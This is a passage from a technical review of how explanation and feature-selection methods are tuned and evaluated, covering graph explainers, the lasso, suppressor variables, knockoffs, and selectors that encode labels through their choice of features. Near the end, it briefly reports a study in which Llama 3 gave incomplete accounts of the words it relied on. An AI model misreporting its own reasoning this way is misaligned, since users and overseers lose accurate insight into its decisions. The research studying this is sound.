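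Miao and colleagues tried β = 0 on Spurious-Motif, a set of artificial graphs in three classes. Each graph joins a motif, which determines the class, to a larger base. In the training graphs, the base matches the motif with probability b, so a network can learn to predict the class from the base instead of the motif. The pairing is random in the test graphs. The table gives averages over ten seeds for two types of network, GIN and PNA.

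| Network | b | Explanation AUC, usual β | Explanation AUC, β = 0 | Test accuracy (%), usual β | Test accuracy (%), β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 0.5 | 79.8 | 66.0 | 51.9 | 46.0 |
| GIN | 0.7 | 74.1 | 65.9 | 49.1 | 49.7 |
| GIN | 0.9 | 72.0 | 66.3 | 44.2 | 49.8 |
| PNA | 0.5 | 83.3 | 82.0 | 68.7 | 59.7 |
| PNA | 0.7 | 86.9 | 78.9 | 64.4 | 58.0 |
| PNA | 0.9 | 88.7 | 80.5 | 57.0 | 53.9 |

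Removing the penalty made the explanations worse in all six cases. Accuracy also fell in four of them, so a user choosing by accuracy would have kept the penalty there. With GIN, the two accuracies were about equal at b = 0.7, but at b = 0.9 removing the penalty raised accuracy by 5.6 points, so the user would have removed it. The random pairing probably makes this test favourable to choosing by accuracy. When held-out data resemble the training data, the base still predicts the class, and a model that relies on it loses less accuracy.

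### A gap in the proof

The third term, I(G; P | Y), also need not be zero for the true pattern. Miao and colleagues argue that it is zero because P = f⁻¹(Y − ε) and ε is independent of G. But P is part of G, so the graph determines the pattern, and I(G; P | Y) equals H(P | Y), the uncertainty about the pattern that remains once the label is known. This is zero only if the label fixes the pattern. The independence of ε doesn't help, because ε and G are no longer independent once we know Y. For example, if the label is 1 and the graph contains the pattern for 0, we can tell that there was noise.

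A small example shows that this matters. Half of the graphs contain a house and have label 1, and the other half contain a ring and have label 0. We then flip 10% of the labels at random. (This fits the theorem's formula if we add modulo 2, so that 1 + 1 = 0.) Knowing the label leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the pattern. The pattern therefore carries 0.53 bits about the label and 1 bit about the graph, so it scores 0.53 − β. At β = 0.6 its score is −0.07, which is worse than the score of 0 for a selector that shows the same uninformative node in every graph.

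Suppose instead that there is no noise and that class 1 has two patterns, a house or a star, each in half of its graphs. The theorem excludes this case by requiring f to be invertible, but real data often look like this. On Mutag, for example, Miao and colleagues count both NO₂ and NH₂ groups as true explanations of why a molecule causes mutations. In the house-and-star example, the true pattern carries 1 bit about the label and 1.5 bits about the graph, so it scores 1 − 1.5β. Now suppose every graph also contains one green and one violet node, both unrelated to the class. A selector that shows the violet node for class 1 and the green node for class 0 conveys 1 bit about the label and only 1 bit about the graph, so it scores 1 − β, which is higher than the true pattern's score for every β above zero.

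The example with noise needs a much larger β than GSAT uses, so it may not matter much in practice. The example with two patterns holds however small β is. Even when there is no noise and each class has a single pattern, the coloured nodes score the same as the true explanation.

*GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of this kind for the losses that GSAT and LRI actually minimise. If every graph contains the same few nodes, one for each class, a model that shows only those nodes can reach the lowest possible expected loss. The proof assumes a selector that gives every node one of two extreme scores. The selector predicts the class and signals it through its choice of node, which is called encoding. The penalty does not prevent this, since a single node is as small as an explanation can be.

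The theorem does not imply that training will end up there. Azzolin and colleagues trained three self-explaining models in the usual way, with settings chosen to encourage sparse explanations, and the results were mixed. On handwritten digits converted to graphs, GSAT highlighted the digit, with an explanation AUC of 82.5 and an accuracy of 94.7%. SMGNN highlighted the background, with an explanation AUC of 43.2, but still classified 86.8% of the digits correctly. The more accurate model also had the better explanations, but nobody could have told from SMGNN's accuracy alone that its explanations were worse than random.

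### Why accuracy cannot set the penalty weight

A weaker form of the fourth premise could still hold. If the important features determine the label and a capable predictor cannot recover the label from the selected features, the selector has probably missed an important one. A clearly poor validation score is therefore a good reason to reject a configuration. But tuning usually means choosing between configurations that all predict well, and choosing between those by score is justified only if higher scores mean better explanations.

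This is unlikely for the penalty weight β, because a looser penalty usually lets more of the input through. With an ideal predictor and unlimited data, accuracy would rise as β shrinks, then stay flat once everything useful gets through. When a tighter penalty gives higher accuracy because noise helps the model generalise, the improvement reflects a property of the predictor, not which features matter.

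Where the validation score barely changes with β, chance determines which value scores best. The LRI paper's muon dataset leaves about 486 collisions for validation. For a classification AUC near 98, that gives a standard error of roughly 0.7 points, or somewhat less for the difference between two models tested on the same collisions. With EGNN, the test scores of LRI-Gaussian and LRI-Bernoulli differed by only 0.3 points, although their explanation AUCs were 94.3 and 78.6. The scores for two values of β could easily be that close.

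Azzolin and colleagues found the extreme case on sentences labelled by sentiment. GSAT used the entire sentence as its explanation and classified 84.0% correctly, while SMGNN highlighted emotionally loaded words and classified 83.0% correctly. The difference is about one standard deviation, which is weak evidence that GSAT is more accurate, but a user choosing by accuracy would have picked GSAT even though its explanation doesn't single out any words.

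Penalties aimed at misleading features have the same problem. Liu and colleagues point out that if the weight is too small, the selector can still drift towards the comments on taste, and if it is too large, the penalty outweighs the prediction term and the selector can no longer distinguish the true cause from irrelevant words. A user without explanation labels has no direct way to find the right weight between these extremes.

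### Prediction as a constraint

The main repair is to stop maximising prediction and to require only that it be good enough. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, did this on images. They first trained a model on the full input. Among the settings whose accuracy came within 5% of that model's, they took the one that selected the fewest features. In symbols, they minimised the number of selected features subject to

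accuracy ≥ full-input accuracy − 5 points.

(Their results imply percentage points. One model they accepted had an accuracy of 92.8%, exactly 5 points below the full model's 97.8%, but slightly less than 95% of it.)

This removes the worst consequence of the fourth premise, because the true pattern is smaller than the whole input and so no longer ties with it. The rule also matches the optimum of training with a penalty under ideal conditions. In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) assumed a selector that makes all-or-nothing choices and a predictor that is always right about any graph it receives, including a fragment. They proved that losses like those of GSAT and LRI are then at their minimum exactly when the explanation is the smallest part of the graph that keeps the label. When the task is to detect whether a motif is present, that is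 a sensible answer for the positive graphs, because putting any other part of the graph back leaves the prediction unchanged.

In practice, predictors learn from the selector's choices, and the smallest selection can then be the worst. L2X, one of the methods Jethani and colleagues tested, selects a fixed number of pixels. On handwritten digits they tried 1, 5, 15, 50, 100 and 200 of the 784 pixels, and their rule chose a single pixel, with an accuracy of 96.0%. Given the same pixels, a separate model trained on random subsets of pixels was right 11.4% of the time, about what guessing achieves with ten digits. The selector had conveyed the digit through the position of the pixel it chose. A constraint on accuracy cannot detect this, and the preference for fewer features makes it more likely.

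The tolerance is also arbitrary. Statisticians use a similar device, the one-standard-error rule, to choose how complex a model should be. They take the simplest model whose cross-validation error is within one standard error of the lowest, because the data are not enough to tell reliably which of the two is better. The 5-point tolerance has no such justification. For 10,000 digit images and an accuracy of 97.8%, one standard error is about 0.15 points, so a 5-point drop is more than thirty standard errors and a real loss of accuracy. For the 300 chest X-rays that Jethani and colleagues used for validation, with a full-input accuracy of 78.0%, one standard error is about 2.4 points, so the same drop is only about two standard errors, which is not far from sampling noise.

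The statistical rule isn't a full solution either, because its tolerance shrinks as the validation set grows. With enough data, it picks the most accurate setting, and the explanation again includes any input that improves the prediction even slightly. How much accuracy to give up for a shorter explanation depends on what the explanation is for, which a standard error doesn't measure.

The choice of tolerance can change which setting is selected. DIR, another self-explaining model, keeps a fixed share of each graph. On the sentiment data of Azzolin and colleagues, it classified 84.3% of sentences correctly when it kept 60% of the graph, and 82.5% when it kept 10%. If accuracy may fall by at most 1 point from its level at the larger share, the selected share is 60%. If it may fall by 5 points, the selected share is 10%, where the explanations highlighted punctuation and words such as "the".

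Users also have to decide what counts as part of an explanation. L2X selects a definite number of pixels, but LRI gives every point a probability, so its explanations have no size until the user sets a cut-off. If some of the full model's accuracy comes from comments on taste, a tight tolerance will force the explanation to include them.

Finally, several explanations may be equally small. In an example from the 2025 paper by Azzolin and colleagues, a graph is positive if it has at least one edge. In a graph with ten edges, each edge is a smallest sufficient explanation, and deleting any one of them would not change the prediction. When the true explanation contains redundant parts, choosing the sparsest setting removes them. In the muon collisions, if one track is enough to classify well, the rule would favour a setting that shows one muon over a setting that shows both.

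## Why the best predictor often uses the wrong variables

Long before anyone trained a neural selector, statisticians studied this problem in linear regression, where they could prove how often the setting that predicts best also finds the right variables.

### The lasso and its penalty

The lasso fits a linear formula and selects variables at the same time. From n observations of a target y and variables x₁, x₂ and so on, it finds the coefficients θ that minimise

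(1/n) · Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σⱼ θⱼxᵢⱼ)² + λ · Σⱼ |θⱼ|.

The penalty on the absolute sizes of the coefficients sets many of them to exactly zero, and the method selects the variables whose coefficients are not zero. The true variables are those with non-zero coefficients in the formula that would predict best with unlimited data. Users normally choose the setting, the penalty weight λ, by cross-validation. For each candidate λ, they split the data into, say, ten parts, fit on nine, measure the prediction error on the tenth, and repeat this for each part. They then keep the λ with the lowest average error.

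In *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2006) studied the λ that predicts best on new data, the value that cross-validation tries to estimate. In their example, only one variable is correlated with the target and the rest are noise. They proved that the probability that this λ selects the wrong set of variables approaches 1 as the sample and the number of variables grow.

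The proof relies on the penalty also shrinking the coefficients it keeps. Suppose the true variable should have a coefficient of 0.6 but the penalty holds it at 0.5. With standardised variables, this adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the prediction error. Loosening the penalty slightly raises the coefficient to 0.55 and lets in a noise variable with a coefficient of 0.05. The added error falls to 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005. In general, if the true variable's coefficient is too small by g and both coefficients rise by δ, the error changes by −2gδ + 2δ². The decrease is proportional to δ and the increase to δ², so a small enough step always improves prediction.

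Leng, Lin and Wahba (2006) showed in *A Note on the Lasso and Related Procedures in Model Selection* that, when only one of d uncorrelated variables matters, the best-predicting lasso selects exactly that variable with probability 1/(2d), however large the sample. With ten variables, that is one time in twenty. When variables are uncorrelated, the lasso moves each ordinary least-squares coefficient estimate towards zero by the same amount. If the estimate for the true variable is too high by δ, the ideal amount is δ, but this removes the noise variables only if all their estimates are smaller than δ in size. So the error on the true variable has to be positive, which has a probability of 1/2, and the largest in size of the d errors, which has a probability of 1/d.

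In simulations with one true and one useless variable, the tuned lasso found the right model in 16% to 27% of runs, close to the predicted 25%, and going from 40 to 4,000 observations made no clear difference. Its squared prediction error was still about a third to a half lower than that of ordinary least squares. With several true variables, the probability of finding the right model provably stays below a fixed number less than 1, whatever the sample size. Because the tuning used the true prediction error, a larger or cleaner validation set would not have helped.

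*Inconsistency of cross-validation for structure learning in Gaussian graphical models* (Lyu, Tai and colleagues, 2023) extended the negative result to correlated normal variables, provided that few of them matter, and proved that cross-validation approaches the λ that predicts best. In simulations on four kinds of graph, cross-validation was among the first of the tested criteria to find all the true connections, but it also included false ones at every sample size.

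### A thousand variables, ten of them real

A larger example, with 1,000 uncorrelated variables, shows the size of the conflict. Ten variables have a true effect of 5 and the other 990 have none. The variables are scaled so that each least-squares estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The lasso sets every estimate whose absolute value is below a threshold t to zero and moves the rest towards zero by t (soft thresholding).

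The prediction risk is the expected sum of the squared errors in the coefficients. A variable with no effect contributes

2[(1 + t²)Φ(−t) − tφ(t)],

where φ(t) is the standard normal density at t and Φ(−t) is the probability of a value below −t. A large effect contributes about 1 + t², because of the noise in its estimate and the shrinkage by t. A higher threshold therefore saves a little on each of the 990 useless variables and costs a lot on each of the ten real ones.

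| Threshold t | True variables kept (of 10) | False variables kept (of 990) | Prediction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 990 | 1,000 |
| 1.95 | 10.0 | 51 | 61 |
| 2.5 | 9.9 | 12 | 75 |
| 3.3 | 9.6 | 1 | 117 |

Prediction is best at a threshold of about 1.95, where five of every six selected variables are false. At 3.3 the selection is almost right, but the prediction risk is nearly twice as high, so a user who tunes on prediction will never choose that threshold.

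However, the selection at 1.95 is better when we rank the variables by the absolute size of their coefficients. The explanation AUC is then 0.999 at a threshold of 1.95 and 0.978 at 3.3. At the lower threshold, the false variables have small coefficients and rank below the true ones, whereas at the higher threshold, a true variable that is dropped ties with almost all the useless ones. The lasso theorems are about recovering the exact set of true variables and apply much less to rankings, so they are a stronger argument against tuning for prediction when the user wants a list of the variables that matter than when the user wants a ranking.

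Most of the conflict in this example arises because one number determines both which variables stay and how far their estimates shrink. If we keep the surviving estimates at full size, the best threshold for prediction rises to about 3.4, which keeps 9.5 true variables and 0.7 false ones, with a risk of only 30. In self-explaining models such as LRI, the penalty weight β likewise determines both which points stand out and how much noise remains on the useful ones, so loosening the penalty can improve prediction for reasons unrelated to selection. None of the theorems covers neural selectors, but this part of the mechanism doesn't depend on linearity.

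### How much data to hold out

Removing the shrinkage does not fully solve the problem. In *Linear Model Selection by Cross-validation*, Shao (1993) studied the choice between linear models that use different variables, without shrinkage. Leave-one-out cross-validation predicts each observation in turn from a model fitted to all the others. Shao proved that the probability of this method choosing the best model does not approach 1 as the data grow. The remedy is to hold out nearly all the data for validation, with the held-out share tending to 1. Shao called this requirement "a somewhat shocking discovery".

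A short calculation for a single split shows why the share matters. Suppose we are deciding whether to add one useless, standardised variable to a model that is otherwise correct. The n_t training observations give it a coefficient b that is pure noise, with a standard deviation of σ/√n_t, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the target. Adding the variable changes the average squared error on the n_v validation observations by about

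b² − 2bm,

where m is the chance covariance between the variable and the noise in the validation set, with a standard deviation of σ/√n_v. If this change is negative, the validation score favours the useless variable. The probability of that is

arctan(2√(n_t/n_v))/π.

The probability is 42% when 80% of the data are used for training and 20% for validation, 35% for an even split, 19% when 90% of the data are used for validation, and 6% when 99% are. It depends only on the ratio n_t/n_v, so collecting ten times as much data and splitting it the same way leaves it unchanged. More data does make b smaller, which reduces the harm to prediction, so someone who only wants predictions need not worry.

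*Model Selection Techniques* (2018) relates the same split to two classic criteria, which both reward a good fit and penalize each extra coefficient. The penalty per coefficient is 2 in the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and ln n in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), where n is the number of observations. A useless variable improves the fit by a random amount, which exceeds AIC's penalty about 16% of the time at any sample size. With 1,000 observations, it exceeds BIC's penalty of 6.9 only 0.9% of the time, and that penalty keeps rising as n grows. Cross-validation behaves like AIC when the validation set is small relative to the training set, and like BIC when the validation set is much larger than the training set.

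Holding out 90% of the data is hardly practical for a neural network, because too little would remain to train it well. Even for simple models, reliable selection can make predictions worse. Yang (2005), in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?*, proved that any criterion certain to find the true model in the long run must have a worst-case prediction error that falls more slowly than the best possible rate. A criterion strict enough to exclude every useless variable will also exclude some weak but real ones, even when keeping them would improve prediction. If a variable's effect is twice its standard error, estimating the effect adds an average of 1 to the prediction error, measured in squared standard errors, while leaving the variable out adds 4. Keeping it therefore gives better predictions on average, but with 1,000 observations BIC drops it nearly three times in four.

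Yang's theorem is about the worst case over many possible truths. For a single fixed truth, *Model Selection Techniques* describes a "bridge criterion" that finds the true model if it is a candidate, and otherwise predicts about as well as the best candidate. The same review recommends BIC's strictness when medical researchers must choose genes to study in costly experiments, since AIC may select several whose effects are too small to be certain.

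### Variables that help without being informative

The false variables discussed so far came from chance patterns in the sample. Other variables improve prediction even with unlimited data, although on their own they have no relation to the label. Statisticians call these suppressor variables.

Let the label be S, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let N be independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. A model receives

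x₁ = S + N and x₂ = N.

The sign of x₁ alone gives the right label 84% of the time. x₂ alone does no better than chance, but x₁ − x₂ equals S exactly, so a model that uses both variables is always right. The best predictor therefore gives x₁ and x₂ weights of equal size and opposite sign. Allowing accuracy to fall up to 5 points below the full model's would not remove x₂ either, because accuracy falls 16 points without it.

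*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical version of this example, which goes back to a 2014 paper by Haufe and others. A blood marker indicates a disease that is equally common in men and women, but the marker's normal level differs by sex. A good model corrects the marker level for the patient's sex. A doctor who sees that sex was important to the prediction might wrongly conclude that it affects the risk of disease.

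One experiment tested how explainers handle suppressors, using artificial images of 8 by 8 pixels. The class affected the upper-left and lower-left corners, while an unrelated distractor affected the upper-left and upper-right corners, which made the upper-right pixels suppressors. With the strongest signal, the linear classifiers were almost perfectly accurate, yet LIME and two methods that shuffle one pixel's values at a time had explanation AUCs of about 0.6. The shuffling methods ranked the upper-right corner, which contains no information about the class, above the lower-left corner, which does. Methods that use the covariance between each pixel and the model's output came close to a perfect score.

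Retuning LIME would not have solved this. If the model's output is a linear formula, an accurate local surrogate has the same slopes at any kernel width, including the slope for the suppressor. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for many popular explainers on a two-variable problem and found that most of them assign importance to the suppressor.

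Whether giving x₂ weight is a mistake depends on what the user wants to know. If the user wants to know what the model relies on, the weight is correct, because the model's accuracy would drop from 100% to 84% if the sensor measuring x₂ failed and returned zero. If the user wants to know which variables are associated with the label, giving x₂ any weight is an error. If the user wants the variables that add information about the label once all the others are known, x₂ should be included. The lasso theorems define true variables in this last way, so a selector that includes a suppressor is right by Meinshausen and Bühlmann's standard but wrong by Wilming's.

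*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) argues that an explainer should credit only variables that are themselves associated with the label, and that every common purpose of explanation requires this, including checking models, making discoveries and choosing interventions. The argument is strong for discovery and intervention. A drug that changed x₂ would do nothing to the disease, however much the model's output depends on x₂. The argument is weaker for checking models, as the failed sensor shows. The criterion also excludes variables that matter only in combination. If the label is 1 exactly when two fair coin tosses differ, neither toss is associated with the label, yet together they determine it.

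Haufe and colleagues also question whether a model "uses" a suppressor. The output changes if only the recorded value of x₂ changes, but it stays the same if the noise N itself changes, because x₁ and x₂ then move together. An explainer that alters one input at a time measures only the first kind of change.

### Choosing a threshold without explanation labels

In the example with 1,000 variables, a user who knows the noise level can choose the threshold of 3.3 without knowing which variables are real. If all 1,000 were useless, the expected number above 3.3 would be 1,000 × 2Φ(−3.3), or about 0.97, so this threshold allows about one false selection. Meinshausen and Bühlmann similarly set the lasso penalty high enough to limit the probability of joining unrelated groups of variables. On a simulated network of 1,000 variables with 600 observations, they found 1,109 of the 1,747 true connections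 and two false ones.

Three more general methods also need only the ordinary data and labels.

**Stability selection** reruns the selector on many random halves of the data and keeps the variables that it selects in at least a share π of the runs, usually between 0.6 and 0.9. If the selector picks q of p variables on average, the expected number of false selections is at most

q² / ((2π − 1)p).

With 1,000 variables and π = 0.9, allowing one false selection means tightening the penalty until each run selects about 28 variables. The bound is cautious, so in the example above this rule would keep only about seven of the ten true variables and almost never a false one. The bound also assumes that the selector does better than random guessing and that all useless variables are equally likely to be selected. The second assumption is doubtful for images and text, where some useless features closely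 track the true ones and others do not.

**StARS**, short for Stability Approach to Regularization Selection, uses subsamples to choose the penalty itself. It was designed for networks, where the task is to select which pairs of variables to connect. If a connection appears in a share θ of the subsamples, its instability is 2θ(1 − θ), the probability that two random subsamples disagree about it. The user starts with a penalty so strong that nothing is selected, then loosens it while the average instability stays below a cut-off, commonly 0.05. The method relies on true connections becoming stable before many false ones appear, and it is designed to include too much rather than too little. It could be very lenient with our 1,000 variables. If each useless variable appeared in 2.5% of the subsamples, the average instability would still be just under 0.05, although every subsample would contain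 about 25 false variables.

**Knockoffs** are decoy variables. For each real variable the user generates an artificial one that has the same correlations with the other variables but, given the real variables, no connection to the label. A model then receives both sets, and each real variable gets a score W equal to its own importance minus its decoy's. For a useless variable, W is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of large negative scores estimates the number of false variables among the large positive ones. The user takes the smallest threshold T for which

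(1 + number of variables with W ≤ −T) / (number of variables with W ≥ T) ≤ q.

This keeps the false-discovery rate, the expected share of false variables in the selection, at or below q. The importance scores can come from any model, including a neural network. A poor model makes the method miss true variables but doesn't break the guarantee. The user must know the joint distribution of the variables well enough to generate convincing decoys, which is a demanding assumption. The rule also can't make small selections. At q = 0.1, it must select at least ten variables or none, which is awkward when only ten are real.

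These methods protect against different errors. In the beer reviews, comments on taste predict the appearance rating in almost any subsample, so stability selection and StARS could both select them. Knockoffs would tend to reject them, provided that the variables also include comments on appearance and that the comments on taste add nothing once those are known. None of the three methods would reject a suppressor, because it helps prediction in every subsample, and it counts as a true discovery for knockoffs because it adds information once the other variables are known.

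All three methods also require each variable to mean the same thing in every example, as a gene, a table column or a pixel in aligned images does. The fifth hit in one particle collision doesn't correspond to the fifth hit in another, so for LRI's point clouds a user could apply these methods only to summary features, not to the individual points that the explanation ranks.

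## Feature selectors that reveal the answer through their choice of features

The lasso selects the same variables for every example, so its selection cannot reveal any particular example's label. A neural selector chooses features separately for each input, so its choice can encode the label, as with L2X's single pixel and the coloured nodes.

*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives a medical example. A selector sees a patient's full record and chooses one feature to give a predictor, which must tell bacterial pneumonia from a cold. The selector gives the patient's height if the record points to pneumonia, and the patient's hair colour otherwise. The predictor can be exactly as accurate as a model that has the whole record just by predicting pneumonia whenever it receives a height. But a doctor reading the explanation would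 conclude that height mattered for the patients with pneumonia.

Choosing one feature out of ten can convey up to log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, enough to identify any of ten classes, and choosing one pixel out of 784 can convey up to 9.6 bits. If the selector may pick up to two pixels, there are 307,721 possible selections, including the empty one, and each can stand for a different set of class probabilities, so encoding also works when the label is uncertain. Jethani and colleagues proved that if the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and each extra feature adds to the penalty, then the best solution for a jointly trained selector and predictor never selects more than one feature per input, even when the true explanation needs two.

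### Why joint training allows it

L2X (short for "learning to explain") and INVASE are two well-known methods that train a selector and a predictor together. Both fit the same general objective, which is to maximise the average of

log p(y | selected features) − λ · (number of selected features),

where p(y | selected features) is the probability that the predictor gives the true label y.

L2X replaces the penalty with a fixed limit of k features. It draws k times from a smooth approximation to picking one feature, keeps every feature drawn at least once and sets the others to zero. INVASE gives each feature its own selection probability, as LRI-Bernoulli does, and replaces the unselected features with a marker that means "hidden". It also trains a third network on the full input, but only to reduce noise in the training signal.

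In both methods, the predictor learns only from inputs that the selector has altered. Suppose that early in training the selector picks height slightly more often for patients with pneumonia. The predictor lowers its error by using this pattern, and the selector then lowers the joint error by strengthening it. The objective rewards strengthening this pattern as much as finding a useful symptom.

Held-out data don't expose encoding as they do ordinary overfitting. The selector works out a new patient's class from the full record, and the predictor reads the code, just as they did in training. A jointly trained selector can therefore get a high validation score even when its explanations are meaningless. Only experiments can show how often this happens.

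### A predictor trained on random selections

To detect encoding, Jethani and colleagues developed EVAL-X, the separate model that exposed L2X's single-pixel code. It works as follows:

1. For each training example, toss a fair coin for every feature and hide the features that come up tails.
2. Train a new predictor to predict the label from the features that remain.
3. Freeze this predictor, give it the selections of the method under test, and measure how well it predicts.

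The coin tosses have nothing to do with the label, so the choice of visible features does not help the new predictor. With enough data and capacity, it learns the true probability of each label given the visible values. If only a patient's height is visible, that is how common pneumonia is among patients of that height. A predictor trained on the selector's own output could also learn the code, so it would not work as a test.

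REAL-X uses the same idea to train a selector. At each step it updates the predictor on randomly masked inputs, then updates the selector to increase that predictor's probability of the true label minus a penalty of λ for each selected feature. The predictor never trains on the selector's choices, so it cannot learn to read the label from which features were selected. Jethani and colleagues also built BASE-X, which differs only in that its predictor does train on the selector's choices, so comparing the two methods shows the effect of this difference.

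They tested all four methods on handwritten digits (60,000 training images and 10,000 test images) and on chest X-rays, where the task was to recognise an enlarged heart. They chose the settings using their 5-point accuracy rule. Two radiologists also ranked the methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough for a diagnosis, with 1 as the best rank.

| Method | Accuracy on digits, own predictor | Accuracy on digits, EVAL-X | Average rank on X-rays |
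|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% | 1.08 |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% | 2.29 |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% | 2.85 |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% | 3.57 |

L2X was the most accurate method on the digits but had by far the worst explanations. BASE-X selected few or no pixels for some 1s and 7s, which could serve as a code for those digits, since an empty selection incurs no penalty. On the X-rays, L2X and BASE-X were right 75.0% and 74.3% of the time with their own predictors, but only 54.0% and 51.7% under EVAL-X, compared with about 50% for guessing.

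The EVAL-X figures for the digits call for some caution. EVAL-X is trained on images in which each of the 784 pixels is kept with probability one half, which leaves about 392 visible, and almost always between 350 and 434. It therefore gets practically no training on selections of a few dozen pixels, and part of the drop for INVASE and BASE-X could come from this. Jethani and colleagues checked EVAL-X against models trained separately for every possible selection and found its AUC at most 0.027 too low, but they did this on data with only 11 features. The comparison also favours REAL-X, whose own predictor learned from the same kind of random masks. The result for L2X still holds, because a single pixel gives very little information about which of ten digits an image shows.

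### Features that decide which other features matter

A selector can also leave out a feature it relies on. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, in patients with chest pain. If troponin is abnormal, a heart scan is the best guide to the risk of death. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. A selector can pass the scan to the predictor in the first case and the X-ray in the second, without passing on the troponin level. The predictor can then infer from the type of image whether troponin was abnormal.

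Jethani and colleagues call such a feature a control flow feature. They proved that joint training with a penalty favours leaving it out, because including it increases the penalty by λ and adds no information beyond what the choice of the other features already conveys. They tested this on artificial data with eleven features, where the sign of the eleventh determines whether the label depends on features 1 and 2 or on features 3 to 6. For each method, they chose the setting with the highest accuracy.

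| Method | AUC, own predictor | AUC, EVAL-X | How often it selected the eleventh feature | Share of relevant features found | Share of selected features that were irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INVASE | 0.803 | 0.740 | 41.1% | 80.6% | 1.3% |
| BASE-X | 0.799 | 0.762 | 35.0% | 84.7% | 1.3% |
| REAL-X | 0.782 | 0.774 | 100% | 98.4% | 10.7% |
| L2X | 0.752 | 0.742 | 24.3% | 78.5% | 22.0% |

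A user who chose between these methods by how well they predicted would have picked INVASE, which left the eleventh feature out of most of its explanations. These omissions are harder to notice than a stray background pixel, because almost everything INVASE selected was relevant. REAL-X always included the eleventh feature, but it predicted slightly worse and selected more irrelevant features.

### Choosing settings with EVAL-X

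EVAL-X needs only the ordinary data and class labels, not explanation labels, so a user could train it once and keep the setting with the best EVAL-X score on validation data. Jethani and colleagues mention this possibility but point out that if the best solution to a method's objective is a code, a configuration of L2X or INVASE can score well on EVAL-X only if its training fell short of that solution. The user would then be choosing a configuration that had optimised its own objective poorly.

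For methods that do not train the two parts jointly, the question is whether a better EVAL-X score means less encoding. Puli and colleagues answered it by first defining encoding precisely. A selection encodes if

P(y | visible values, and the selector chose these features) ≠ P(y | visible values)

for some set of inputs with non-zero probability. A height of 170 cm says almost nothing about pneumonia, but a height of 170 cm that the selector chose to show settles the matter. They proved that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score, measured as the average log-probability of the true label, never encodes. Below the best possible score there is no such guarantee.

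Their counterexample has three features, a, b and c, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label equals a with 90% probability if c = 1, and equals b with 90% probability if c = 0. The table compares four selectors. A log-probability closer to zero is better.

| What the selector shows | Does it encode? | EVAL-X, average log-probability | EVAL-X, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| c, and whichever of a and b decides the label | no | −0.33 | 90% |
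| only whichever of a and b decides the label | yes | −0.44 | 90% |
| always a | no | −0.61 | 70% |
| always c | no | −0.69 | 50% |

If the explanation may contain only one feature, the encoding selector has the highest EVAL-X accuracy. It also ties for the highest when there is no limit, because EVAL-X predicts that the label equals the value it receives, and the selector picks a feature whose value matches the label 90% of the time. A user who applied the 5-point rule to EVAL-X accuracy would therefore choose the encoding selector, since it shows fewer features.

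REAL-X fails in the same way. Puli and colleagues built images from four patches, two of which are animal pictures. The colour of another patch determines which animal sets the label, "cat" or "dog". When they allowed REAL-X to select only one patch, it selected the deciding animal and left out the colour on every image. REAL-X prevents the selector and predictor from sharing a private code, but a tight limit on the number of selected features can still cause encoding.

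Their proposed fix, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α · (information that the choice adds about the label, once the values are visible).

In the example with a, b and c, the encoding selector's choice adds about 0.10 nats (0.15 bits) of information. A selector that does not encode cannot score below −0.69 on this problem, so any α above 2.5 ranks the encoding selector last. Puli and colleagues used α = 20, which lowers the encoding selector's score to about −2.5. On the animal images, a selector that hides the colour patch scores higher on EVAL-X than one that always shows the same animal patch (−0.41 versus −0.61), but lower on STRIPE-X (−0.87 versus −0.61).

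STRIPE-X is the better score for choosing settings, but it adds a setting of its own, the weight α on its penalty. α has to be larger when the code is weaker, and the proof gives a sufficient α for each pair of explanations, not one value that works for all of them. A value of 20 was adequate for selectors that Puli and colleagues already knew to be encoding or not. Estimating the penalty requires another model, which predicts the selector's choice from the visible values, with and without the label, and setting α to 20 multiplies any error in that estimate by 20.

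Both scores can also fail if the EVAL-X predictor is badly trained. Puli and colleagues describe a predictor that wrongly predicts class 1 with certainty whenever it receives one noise feature, and class 0 whenever it receives another. A selector that shows it the noise feature that matches the true class then gets a perfect EVAL-X score. REAL-X is particularly at risk because it trains its selector against a predictor whose mistakes the selector can learn to exploit.

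Even with perfect estimates, neither score can distinguish the true causes of an answer from features that are only correlated with them. For example, a selector that always shows the comments on a beer's taste may not reveal the answer through its choice of features, even if those comments are only correlated with the true cause.

Encoding can also occur without joint training. Puli and colleagues asked Llama 3, a language model, to judge short film reviews and list every word it had relied on. Some of the reviews ended with an instruction to swap the two adjectives. In more than 70% of cases, the model listed the adjective that described the film but not the sentence that determined which adjective that was.

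### Choosing only from what is already visible

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, set a stricter standard. They define label leakage in much the same way as Puli and colleagues define encoding. Feature leakage occurs when the choice of features reveals something about the values of the hidden ones. They prove that a selector is free of both kinds of leakage exactly when the probability of each selection depends only on the values of the selected features.

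Their example has two features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a label equal to their sum:

| Features | What the selector shows | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | first feature = 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | second feature = 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | second feature = 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | nothing | 0 |

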